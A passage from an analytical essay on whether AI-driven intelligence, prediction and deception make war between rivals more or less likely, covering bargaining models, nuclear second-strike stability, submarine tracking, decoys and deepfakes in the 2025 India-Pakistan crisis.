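Benjamin Jensen and two colleagues at CSIS used this reasoning to argue that AI could strengthen deterrence by reducing uncertainty. They added that warnings about AI and accidental war had mostly gone untested. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, called better inferences about a rival's capabilities and intentions a "boon" for deterrence, provided that the algorithms are reliable and the data behind them has little bias. She also warned that speed and autonomy could undermine reassurance. A rival has less reason to back down if it fears that the other side's systems will strike anyway.

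One result from the CSIS wargame described earlier supports the argument. In the last round, the rival launched conventional strikes across the region. Players who had received an estimate of its AI capabilities answered with limited strikes, while those without one chose a more aggressive conventional response. This was the only statistically significant difference among several comparisons in a small group, so it may be due to chance. The game also tested the effect of information about a rival's AI rather than information gained through AI.

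#### Surprise attack

Besides correcting beliefs, early warning could reduce the advantage of striking first. Fearon showed that this advantage shrinks the bargaining range, because each side must get enough from peace to resist the temptation to attack. In the earlier example, A wins with probability 0.6. If that probability rises to 0.75 when A strikes first and falls to 0.45 when B does, A needs a share of at least 0.65 to stay peaceful, but B will concede no more than 0.55. Both would still prefer a deal to war, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

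If better warning reduces the advantage of surprise, so that A's chance of winning is 0.65 when it strikes first and 0.55 when B does, a bargaining range opens again between 0.55 and 0.65. It opens because a surprise attack is less likely to work, even though neither side has become friendlier.

*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a blog post based on a summer research project at Stanford, gives this kind of reason for expecting AI prediction to favor defenders over the next five to fifteen years. Its author admits that public sources probably exaggerate the defensive uses, because governments advertise those and hide the offensive ones.

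#### False alarms

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Horowitz (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that software that recognized a launch faster could give leaders more time to think, and so less reason to respond hastily to a false warning. Software might also avoid some of the mistakes that tired or badly trained people make.

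Jensen and his colleagues suggested another reason for optimism. Wars are rare, while extra surveillance flights are common and almost always lead to nothing, so a model trained on that record would be unlikely to treat a few more flights as the start of a war. But the same training could make it slow to recognize a real attack. Making any warning system more sensitive catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. To catch more attacks with fewer false alarms, a system has to be better at distinguishing attacks from harmless activity.

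Horowitz's argument depends on the software working, even though developers must train it largely on simulated attacks and an enemy may try to deceive it. It also depends on users trusting the software about as much as it deserves. Horowitz also expects governments to take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are confident in their second-strike capability, since they can then wait more safely. He acknowledges that there is not yet any real evidence on how AI affects nuclear strategic stability.

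Governments have invested in warning systems for decades on the assumption that they make war less likely. CSIS's *Under The Nuclear Shadow* questioned whether that assumption still holds for the newest systems. In exercises from the same research, according to War on the Rocks, worries about escalation could make decision-makers reluctant to use tools that might have clarified the crisis. That reluctance could leave them without information that might help prevent a war.

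#### The cost of a war

A government can also misjudge its own strength. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* lists wars that began with a false expectation of quick victory, including Germany's in 1914, Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The article warns that an advantage in AI could inspire the same overconfidence. But its examples also suggest that a sound estimate of the costs might help prevent a war, if leaders believed it before they attacked.

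*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models brinkmanship between two rivals, who raise the stakes of a confrontation until one concedes or a disaster happens that neither controls. The one that concedes gets a payoff of 1, the winner gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Each side has only an estimate of what winning would be worth to itself.

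They found that peace becomes more likely when both sides' estimates of what they stand to gain become more accurate without becoming higher on average. A government that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, while one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The first effect is stronger because one concession is enough to end the confrontation. If winning is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 2, the model's formulas give about a 67% chance of avoiding disaster when the rivals know almost nothing about their own stakes, and about a 79% chance when both know them exactly.

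The model assumes that the two sides start out alike and that their stakes are unrelated. If only one side's information improves slightly, peace still becomes more likely, but by half as much as when both sides' information improves. If the rivals start out unequal, a one-sided improvement can make peace less likely. AI that is available to both sides might therefore do more good than AI that only one side has, which conflicts with the aims of governments that are adopting it to get ahead.

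#### Claims and assumptions

AI could also help a government check what its rival tells it. Japan could not prove its strength in 1904, but a modern government can compare a rival's claims with satellite images, shipping records and other evidence. AI reduces the work of making such comparisons, including those used to monitor agreements. Such checks might also help a government assess its rival's AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concluded that more shared knowledge of frontier AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, but that what a country learned could also alarm it.

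Another hope is that AI will disrupt groupthink, the tendency of close advisers to settle on one view and stop questioning it. Leo Keay makes a version of this argument in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense institute RUSI. Keay ran a language model through imagined wars hundreds of times, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Decisive victories were rare, and most runs ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining after severe damage. An adviser who expected a quick win would at least have to explain why most runs ended differently.

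Keay presents the simulations as possible paths rather than predictions, and wants people to keep making the decisions. Keay gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, so it may have repeated the expert assumptions it was meant to challenge. Keay found that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions, but this is weaker confirmation if insights from such exercises also went into the simulations' design.

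### The problem of resolve

Most of these tools would be better at measuring capabilities than resolve, meaning how much a government is willing to suffer for what is at stake. Fearon showed that uncertainty about resolve can cause a war by itself. Suppose A knows that it would beat B with probability 0.6 but does not know how much B wants to avoid fighting. If avoiding the fighting is worth 0.3 to B, B will concede up to 0.9 of what is at stake. If it is worth only 0.05, B will concede at most 0.65. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, and avoiding the fighting is still worth 0.1 to A, it can expect 0.7 from demanding 0.9 and only 0.65 from the safe demand. A therefore demands 0.9, and war follows half the time. An AI that counted every missile B owned would not change this, because A would still not know B's resolve.

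In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had reason to give them even if it planned to stay out. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how strongly Germany backed Austria because he did not want to look like the aggressor. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have realized until July 29 that Germany needed a stronger warning.

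The best reply is that rivals can observe evidence of resolve. A government can back up its words by building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad, or making public promises that would be politically damaging to break. These are costly signals, and better intelligence makes the other side less likely to miss or misread them. It might also let governments avoid the most dangerous signals, such as mobilization, which is convincing partly because it creates a real risk of war. In the first round of the CSIS game, players who knew about the rival's AI thought that AI-enabled networks would pick up the mildest signals, and they chose these signals ten times, compared with four times in the other group.

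The reply has a limit, because a government can notice a signal without having reason to believe it. A bluffing government can risk mild signals too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that as AI agents become more capable, the incentive to keep secrets will matter more than any difficulty in exchanging information. The objection is most serious between nuclear powers with secure second-strike capabilities. Each already knows the other could destroy it, so the outcome of a crisis depends mainly on who is willing to back down.

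Sometimes a state's resolve cannot be detected because its government has not yet decided what to do. The British cabinet did not decide to enter the First World War until early August 1914, so in July Berlin could not have learned from any spy or sensor what Britain would do. At best, Germany could have estimated that British intervention was a serious possibility. Because a war with Britain would be so damaging, that might have been enough to make Germany more careful.

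## The case that accurate information can provoke war

Better information can also make war between rivals more likely. It can embolden a government that would otherwise have been cautious, reveal where a rival's nuclear weapons are, or show that the rival will soon be too strong to fight. These dangers exist even when leaders are neither foolish nor eager for war.

### How a useful tool can embolden a cautious state

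In the earlier bargaining example, the tool reduced the risk of war because A was ready to gamble on a high demand, which a strong B will fight over. A makes that demand only if it thinks the chance that B is weak is more than one-third. Otherwise it makes a safe demand.

Now suppose A starts out only 30% confident that B is weak. Without the tool it makes the safe demand and there is no war. If the tool is right 80% of the time, a report that B is weak raises A's confidence to

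(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63,

so A makes the high demand. War follows whenever B is strong and the tool calls it weak, which happens 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the time. The same tool that cut the risk of war from 50% to 10% for a gambling A raises it from zero to 14% for a cautious one.

| Accuracy of the tool | Risk of war if A starts 30% confident | Risk of war if A starts 50% confident |
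|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0% | 50% |
| 54% | 32% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 50% |
| 70% | 21% | 15% |
| 80% | 14% | 10% |
| 90% | 7% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Below about 54% accuracy, a cautious A ignores the tool, because a report of weakness would not raise A's confidence above one-third. Just above that point, A starts to act on a tool that is wrong almost half the time, and the risk of war jumps to about 32%. The risk then falls steadily as accuracy improves, reaching zero when the tool is perfect.

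A benefits from using the 80% tool, which raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to about 0.57. B's expected payoff falls from 0.50 to about 0.40. Of the 0.10 that B loses, about 0.07 goes to A and about 0.03 is lost on average in the extra wars. A government in A's position would have good reason to buy the tool even if it knew that the tool would sometimes lead to war.

Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, studied the same problem without limiting B to two types. A thinks its chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Before making a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it receives one piece of good or bad news. This might come from spies or a skirmish, or from watching someone else's war, as European officers did during the American Civil War. The stronger A really is, the more likely the news is to be good. If a war would cost each side 0.1, Fey's formulas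 give these results:

| News A receives | A's demand | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Bad | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Good | 0.92 | 0.67 |

After bad news, A lowers its demand, but not by enough to offset the greater chance that B is strong, so B refuses more often. After good news, A raises its demand slightly, but B is now more likely to be weak, so it refuses less often.

Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average risk of war with news is about 0.76, which is still lower than the 0.80 without it. If the destruction from a war would fall equally on both sides, a single piece of news raises the average risk only when the war would destroy more than about nine-tenths of what is at stake. Fey's result therefore shows that a particular honest report can leave a government closer to war than no report would, but not that intelligence usually makes war more likely. These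 risks are far higher than in any ordinary crisis, because A starts out knowing nothing about its chances and gets only one offer.

The political scientist William Reed had earlier found that less uncertainty means less war, provided that the average estimate of a rival's strength stays the same. Fey replied that real news also changes the estimate, and with it the state's demands. Accurate news can even make a state less certain. For example, A may be 75% sure that B is weak until evidence of B's strength lowers that to 60%.

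The risk of war goes to zero as reports accumulate, but a handful may not be enough. If A receives five reports and a war would cost the two sides combined less than about 12% of the prize, there is at least a one-in-six chance that the reports will make war more likely than no reports at all. A second round of bargaining does not help either. B could accept A's first offer before A learns more, but A asks for too much because it knows that only the weakest kinds of B would want to settle early.

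*Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012), by Philip Arena and Scott Wolford, models a state that decides how much to spend on weapons and how much on intelligence. Spending more on intelligence gives the state a more accurate estimate of its rival. Arena and Wolford found that a rational state may choose a level of spying that can produce a report making war more likely than it would be without spying. Fey showed that information can also make war more likely when the state did not choose to gather it.

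Evidence from real wars is mixed. According to Fey, a 2008 study by Kristopher Ramsay found little support for the idea that battles end wars by revealing who is stronger, while Jeffrey Kaplow and Erik Gartzke found preliminary evidence in 2014 that less uncertainty means less conflict. Fey expected this, since an average can hide both cases where information helped and cases where it hurt, but that also makes the theory hard to refute.

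#### Learning one's own strength

Information about a state's own forces can also provoke war. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can spend resources to learn privately how strong it is before a rival makes it an offer. Governments do this through military exercises and weapons tests. Russia, for instance, held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be.

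If checking costs too much, the state doesn't check, neither side knows more than the other, and they reach a deal. If checking costs little, the state always checks, and it fights if it learns that it is too strong to accept the offer. The risk of war is highest at intermediate costs. In one of the paper's illustrations, the two sides are evenly matched on average and a war costs each of them about a quarter of the prize. The formulas give a 17% risk of war when checking costs less than 0.7% of the prize. The risk then rises toward 33% as the cost approaches 6.25%, and drops to zero above 6.25%.

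The risk of war rises because the rival cannot see whether the state has checked its own strength. When checking gets harder, the state does it less often, so the rival feels safe making a less generous offer. A state that did check and found itself strong is then more likely to refuse, and this outweighs the effect of less frequent checking. In other cases in the model, learning prevents war. If the state's strength is very uncertain and war would do fairly little damage, the rival may make an offer so low that the state would refuse it if it had not checked. A state that checks may discover that it is weak and accept.

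AI that makes simulated battles cheaper would lower the cost of checking. In this example, if that cost fell from unaffordable to expensive, it would create a risk of war, and a further fall would remove only about half of that risk. Sorokin and Winter's model of brinkmanship had a more hopeful result, but it assumed that both sides learned about their own stakes, whereas in this example only one side can learn and the other has to guess whether it did.

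### Finding a rival's nuclear weapons

In most of these models, B's strength does not change when A learns about it. Nuclear forces are different, because A may be able to destroy any missile it can find. A country can often let a rival count its missiles without weakening deterrence, but it may lose its second-strike capability if the rival also knows where they are.

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, and Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Both methods depend on the enemy not knowing where to aim. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warned that new technologies could together allow constant tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. This would weaken deterrence and contribute to an arms race, though the same technologies might also help nuclear forces survive.

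AI is well suited to finding truck-mounted missiles. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software. Speed matters most, because the area where a launcher could be grows with the square of the time since someone last saw it. A launcher that can drive 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 11,300 square kilometers after an hour, but within only about 113 after six minutes. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures. An attacker with a limited number of warheads might be able to cover the smaller area.

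Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them. In an interview that the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours published in 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said AI might help by combining faint traces from many sources, including sonar, the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. Sensors would be most useful in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Soviet submarines had to cross to reach the open Atlantic. The US Navy tracked them fairly well for parts of the Cold War, but never well enough to destroy the whole force at once.

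#### The technical doubts

As Horowitz pointed out, an attacker that finds a launcher must still pass its location to a weapon, and the weapon must arrive before the launcher moves. A land-based missile takes up to about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Even if the attacker knew the launcher's exact location when firing the missile, the launcher could drive 30 kilometers before the warhead landed, and the attacker would have to redirect the warhead in flight to hit it.

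The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once, since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival has 100 launchers and submarines, and each strike has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is about 37%. To be 90% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each. No one can rehearse such an attack against the real targets. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed with Winter-Levy, doubted that a president would simply trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon.

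Eli Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics as ways of finding submarines. Only AI applied to sonar recordings offered a real improvement, and it was incremental. Sanchez concluded that submarine forces that can survive an attack today face no meaningful threat in the near term. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, noted that countries can use the same sensors and underwater drones to guard their own submarines. This should help Russia and China most, because their submarines generally stay closer to home. By contrast, an article from City St George's, University of London, argued that each advance in AI and computing power makes submarines easier to detect. However, designers are also improving submarines, and better software cannot recover sounds that microphones did not pick up.

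*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest case on the other side. It argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware by a factor of ten for a country with a large lead in AI, while its rival still paid the old prices. The leading country might then be able to afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, fleets of underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites spot, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any missiles that survive.

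Pimpale's figures don't fully support that conclusion. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A tenfold saving would only make the two cost the same, and Pimpale's example of a cheap interceptor, at $100,000, would require a hundredfold saving. If AI eliminated all spending on research, development and administration at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, between 31% and 51% of their costs would remain. A tenfold saving would therefore also require much cheaper parts and manufacturing, which Pimpale expects AI to help with too. But satellites and interceptors would take years to build in plain view, and the weaker side has cheap countermeasures, such as faster trucks and decoys.

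#### Why fear comes before capability

An attacker would want to be almost certain of success before it struck, but a defender has reason to worry about even a small chance of losing its whole deterrent. So AI tracking could damage strategic stability while it is still far too weak to make a first strike sensible.

A government that is sure its submarines will survive can wait for a warhead to land before it responds, but one that expects to lose its weapons in the first strike has to decide while it has only a warning from its sensors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how this could push nuclear powers toward hair-trigger alert, where they have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Pimpale expects a country in this position to build more missiles, raise its level of alert and rely more on launching as soon as its sensors report an attack. The stronger country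 may have wanted better tracking only to protect itself, but it would then face a larger arsenal on higher alert, which starts a spiral. The two countries could instead negotiate limits on satellites and interceptors, but Pimpale doubts that the leading country would have much reason to agree.

The weaker side may also take more risks with its own AI. Horowitz argues that governments are more careful with AI when they are confident in their ability to launch a second strike. By the same reasoning, a state that fears losing its weapons may accept a less reliable system because it is faster, even one that takes people out of the decision to launch. The Soviet Union built one such system, Perimeter, during the Cold War. Accounts of how it worked differ, but most suggest that if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local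 commanders.

Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan will find automation more tempting than the United States does. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for automating nuclear forces, and in 2016 the general in charge of the US bomber force wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, partly because of its nuclear role. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has been developing an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, though how close it is to deployment is disputed. These examples fit the argument about insecurity, but Horowitz also argues that autocratic rulers may prefer machines because they often distrust their own soldiers. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so these cases cannot show whether insecurity or the type of government matters more.

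If Horowitz is right, the two dangers reinforce each other. The better one side can track nuclear forces, the more reason the other side has to automate its response. A false belief that the technology works could have the same effect. Horowitz expects the greatest danger soon after armed forces adopt a system, when they are most likely to trust it too much and take risks in a crisis because they think they can see everything.

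### A rival about to pull ahead

*Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017), a review of the research, describes uncertainty as one of two major causes of costly conflict. The other is commitment problems, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Fearon used this idea to explain preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The declining state may attack even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger.

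Suppose A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 a year for the next ten years. If they fight today, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner keeps the territory for all ten years, and the war costs each side 1. Both know that after the first year B will have a new weapon that cuts A's chance of winning to 0.2.

Fighting now is worth 10 × 0.6 − 1 = 5 to A and 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3 to B. Both would prefer to split the yield, with 0.6 a year for A and 0.4 for B, because that would give A 6 and B 4 over the ten years. But once B has the weapon, it can expect 9 × 0.8 − 1 = 6.2 from fighting over the remaining nine years, and only 3.6 from keeping its promise. It will then demand new terms that leave A at most 9 − 6.2 = 2.8. Even if B hands over the whole of the first year's yield, A can get at most 3.8 by waiting, which is less than the 5 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

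A has no way to make B keep its promises. Neither side has misjudged anything, and better intelligence about B's strength or resolve would not help, because A already knows both.

Uncertainty might have prevented the war. If A had thought the weapon had only a 50% chance of working, waiting could have been worth up to 5.6 on average, and A would not have needed to attack. With a perfect forecast, A would have attacked whenever the weapon was going to work, so the risk of war would have risen from zero to 50%. But if A had put the chance at 80%, it would have attacked without a forecast, and a perfect forecast would have prevented war in the 20% of cases where the weapon was going to fail.

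The size of the shift matters too. If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.4, B could compensate A with concessions in the first year. In this example, war is unavoidable if A's future chance is below one-third.

Governments have faced this temptation before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so a government can see a rival's rise coming and still decide against war. One likely reason is the losses a war would bring. If each side in the example lost 3 from fighting instead of 1, attacking now would be worth only 3 to A, while waiting could be worth up to 5.8.

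AI could cause a sudden shift of this kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes possible advances that would give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power by neutralizing its rivals' nuclear weapons. A state that expected a rival to gain this monopoly would have reason to act early, perhaps by attacking the rival's AI projects rather than its army. Secure nuclear forces deter such a war by threatening very heavy losses. If one state learned to track another's nuclear forces, the tracked state might fear that it would soon be defenseless, and the state tracking them might think it could win with acceptable losses.

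#### How much better AI would help

Sufficiently accurate AI would remove the danger that partial information emboldens a cautious state, because if A knew exactly what B would accept, it would never demand too much. But as a tool improves, it may pass through the dangerous intermediate levels of accuracy in the table. Because wars are rare, a government would struggle to tell how accurate its tool had become.

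Better tracking of nuclear forces makes the problem worse. If each side could locate all the other's weapons and destroy them in time, each would have reason to fire first in a crisis. Perfect warning would not fix that by itself, because a country that saw the attack coming would still have to launch within minutes or lose its missiles. Countries would need ways to protect their weapons even after a rival had found them.

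Perfect AI would not make a rising state keep its promises, and it could show a declining rival exactly how little time it had left to act. To keep the declining state from attacking in that time, the two sides would have to slow the shift in power, make fighting more damaging, or find a promise that the rising state could not easily break.

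## The case that AI will make rivals harder to read

Some scholars expect AI to leave governments less sure of what they are looking at, because their rivals can use it to hide forces, fake evidence and mislead software. In most of the arguments so far, by contrast, better tools have helped a government know more, for good or ill.

### Fog-of-war machines

In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that early in the new century it would be possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth." In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist (2023), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued that such hopes keep failing for reasons that faster computers will not remove. Geist expects states to build "fog-of-war machines," automated systems for planning and carrying out deception. According to a review of the book in *Insight Turkey*, these machines would combine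 decoys, spoofed radar and radio signals, fabricated images and false data aimed at a rival's software. Some deceptions would try to make a rival believe something false, while others would make the evidence so ambiguous that several explanations fit it equally well.

In the Second World War, British planners convinced Germany that the Allies would land at Pas-de-Calais rather than in Normandy. But *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) points out that planners often worked haphazardly, and that commanders hesitated to put effort into a trick that would be worse than useless if the enemy saw through it. Machine learning makes deception more systematic. One program produces fakes while another tries to spot them, and each improves by learning from the other. This method, which produces convincing pictures of people who don't exist, can also produce convincing sensor readings of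 nonexistent weapons.

Geist thinks this contest favors the hider, who knows the truth and only has to create doubt. A government can study its own missile launchers as closely as it likes and test its decoys in simulations before using them. Its rival must train software on occasional glimpses, some of them staged. The hider can also make real equipment look slightly fake, which spoils the examples the rival needs to learn to tell real from fake.

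More data may not remove an analyst's doubt. Suppose an analyst thinks a shape in a satellite image is equally likely to be a launcher or a decoy. The analyst checks three more images, and the shape looks like a launcher in all of them. A real launcher always would, but if the decoy always would too, the two remain equally likely.

| What the analyst assumes about decoys | Chance that the launcher is real |
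|---|---|
| Each image has a separate 90% chance of exposing a decoy | 99.9% |
| One decoy in ten is good enough to pass in every image | 91% |
| Every decoy is good enough to pass in every image | 50% |

Three hundred more images would not change the last two figures. To choose between the rows, the analyst has to know how good the rival's decoys are, and images in which everything looks right cannot show that. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Lin (2025) makes the more general point that making sense of unreliable data takes a theory about which data to discount, and that this theory has to come from outside the data. A spy's report on the decoys might help, but the spy might be lying.

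Geist's other reason comes from computer science. If 40 objects on a map could each be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a trillion possible combinations, and each extra object doubles the number. Software has to consider combinations rather than judge each object separately, because one launcher may leave several traces as it moves and the software has to work out which traces belong together. In the worst case, adding data increases the work faster than anyone can add computing power, and the answer is useless if it comes after the launchers have moved.

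Lin admired the book but qualified this part of it. The mathematical result applies to the worst possible battlefield, and most real ones may be easier. Software can also look for an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing but may be badly wrong if the designers' assumptions fail. An enemy would have good reason to find those assumptions and make them fail. So the mathematics alone cannot show that a particular country's launchers will stay hidden.

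Lin found more reassurance in how states respond when their weapons become easier to detect or stop. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, jammed the radar and dropped chaff, which creates false echoes. When missile defenses threatened ballistic missiles, designers gave each missile several warheads and added devices to help them get through. A country that learned its submarines were becoming visible would very likely change them too.

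### Safer missiles, warier governments

The last chapter of Geist's book is called "A Case for (Tempered) Optimism." If AI helps hiders more than finders, nuclear powers keep their second-strike capability, and there is less danger of AI tracking their missiles. Lonergan contrasted this with the view in *Superintelligence Strategy* that advanced AI could make a disarming strike possible.

Geist and Blumenthal had expected the same deception to create a "more jittery world" in which countries could no longer tell whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Even two governments that sincerely wanted to build trust would struggle, because neither could rule out that the other was pretending. They might be safe from a disarming strike and still keep arming against each other. Geist is optimistic about nuclear deterrence, but his optimism doesn't extend to this spiral of distrust.

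### Spotting a tank and predicting an invasion

Deception is only part of the difficulty. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) treats AI as a cheap source of prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. Prediction is used together with good data and clear judgment about what to predict and what to do with the answer, so both become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. A delivery company has plenty of data and knows what it wants, but in war data are scarce and unreliable, and people disagree about the goals.

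Recognizing a tank is the easier kind of problem because a government can collect thousands of labeled photographs and test its software on another thousand that the software wasn't trained on. If it gets 950 right, its true accuracy on similar pictures is very probably within 1.5 percentage points of 95%.

Predictions of a decision to invade are much harder to test. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* reports that 17% of international crises since 1945 reached full-scale war. Software that always predicted "no full-scale war" would have been right 83% of the time without helping anyone identify which crises would escalate. A government's new tool might correctly predict that six crises in a row will stop short of full-scale war. If each crisis had a 17% chance of reaching it, the software that always gives the same answer would also get all six right about a third of the time. The leaders and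 weapons would have changed by the time there were enough wars to test the tool properly.

*Value of Expertise For Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* compared 106 expert and 169 novice forecasts of what adversaries would decide in eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. AI could easily improve on that low standard and still be too unreliable to depend on when deciding whether to go to war.

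For weeks before Russia attacked Ukraine in February 2022, American officials publicly warned that it would. But Goldfarb and Lindsay, in The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, noted that almost everyone then overestimated Russia and underestimated Ukraine. They blamed Russia's own misjudgment more on the isolation of its leaders than on poor data, and doubted that AI could fix that.

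Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT's release and assigned judgment to people. By 2026 AI was drafting whole intelligence reports, so that part of their argument may soon be outdated. A model trained on a lot of history can also reason about a crisis without thousands of labeled examples of invasions to learn from, but its track record would be just as hard to check.

### How a rival can defeat prediction

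A state can also change its behavior if it knows that software is modeling it. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) expected enemies to respond to better prediction by pursuing unexpected aims, corrupting the data and spreading more disinformation.

Suppose a patrol boat can guard only one of two straits, and a rival wants to slip a ship past it. Out of habit, the rival uses the northern strait 70% of the time. Software that detects this habit will always send the patrol north and catch the ship 70% of the time. Once the rival realizes this, it can choose by tossing a coin, and the patrol will succeed only half the time, however good the software is. The rival might do even better by using the northern strait whenever little is at stake and switching to the southern one when a trip is important.

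Moving at random is much easier for one ship than for an army. An invasion can take months of preparation, and no country can realistically move 100,000 soldiers around at random, so a rival can hide the date of an attack more easily than the build-up for it.

Unpredictability also has a drawback for a state that wants peace. In the earlier trust example, restraint was worthwhile when a state was at least two-thirds confident that its rival would show restraint in return. If a peaceful rival showed restraint only half the time, to confuse the software monitoring it, restraint would not be worthwhile even for a state certain that its rival was peaceful.

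### Fabricated videos in the 2025 India–Pakistan crisis

Insight Turkey criticized Geist's book for saying little about regions such as South Asia, where a crisis has since shown how fabricated media can spread. On April 22, 2025, militants attacked tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. On May 7, India said it had launched missile strikes on Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Pakistan denied any part in the April attack and claimed to have shot down Indian jets and drones. Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) noted that outsiders could not quickly verify some of these claims, which left room for false ones.

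That night a deepfake, a realistic video made with AI, appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. It reached prime-time television debates before anyone debunked it, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*. Two others appeared to show India's foreign minister apologizing for the strikes and President Trump threatening to "destroy Pakistan." The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) compared the campaign to the propaganda around Russia's war in Ukraine. In *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, Khan (2025), one of the center's writers, called the flow of propaganda strategic and blamed mainstream newsrooms as well as social media.

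Most of the evidence concerns the public. Digital Rights Foundation's *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026) found that disinformation rose steadily during the conflict and made life harder for people caught up in it. Officials are known to have exposed fakes. Sagar and Mahajan (2025) write in *The Digital Frontier* that the Indian government's fact-checkers quickly debunked the video of the foreign minister.

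There is little public evidence that a fake changed a military decision, though governments would probably keep such evidence secret. Pakistan's commanders did not need a video to know how many jets they had lost, and India's had their own radar. The fakes also did not prevent the two sides from agreeing to a ceasefire on May 10.

Fabricated media could still affect officials through the public, because a government may find it harder to stop fighting if its voters believe their country is winning. South Asian Voices argued that fake news is especially destabilizing between India and Pakistan because of their almost 80 years of rivalry and the speed of their recent crises. It added that balanced reporting struggled to keep up with the news. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much public pressure the fakes created in 2025 or whether either government gave in to it.

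### Did a person decide?

A government can know what its rival did without knowing who or what decided to do it. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy mainly wanted to know how far the Soviet Union was willing to go. Governments try to answer such questions by assuming that rival leaders deliberate, feel fear and understand what a warning shot means. Erskine and Miller argue that AI can undermine this assumption even when a person gives the order, because that person may simply have accepted a machine's recommendation.

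In this example, two navies face each other, and one government is 60% confident that the other is peaceful. A peaceful government would choose to pull its ships back 80% of the time, and a hostile one 20% of the time. In the last column, software makes the choice half the time and is equally likely to send the ships forward or pull them back, whatever its government wants.

| What the rival does | Trust if a person certainly chose | Trust if software may have chosen |
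|---|---|---|
| Pulls back | 86% | 74% |
| Advances | 27% | 45% |

When a machine might be responsible, the advance is less alarming and the retreat is less reassuring. Pulling back twice would then raise trust to 84%, slightly less than pulling back once did when a person was certainly in charge.

The example probably overstates the effect. Governments choose and configure their own software, so its behavior is some evidence of what they want. A hostile government could also order an advance and blame the software.

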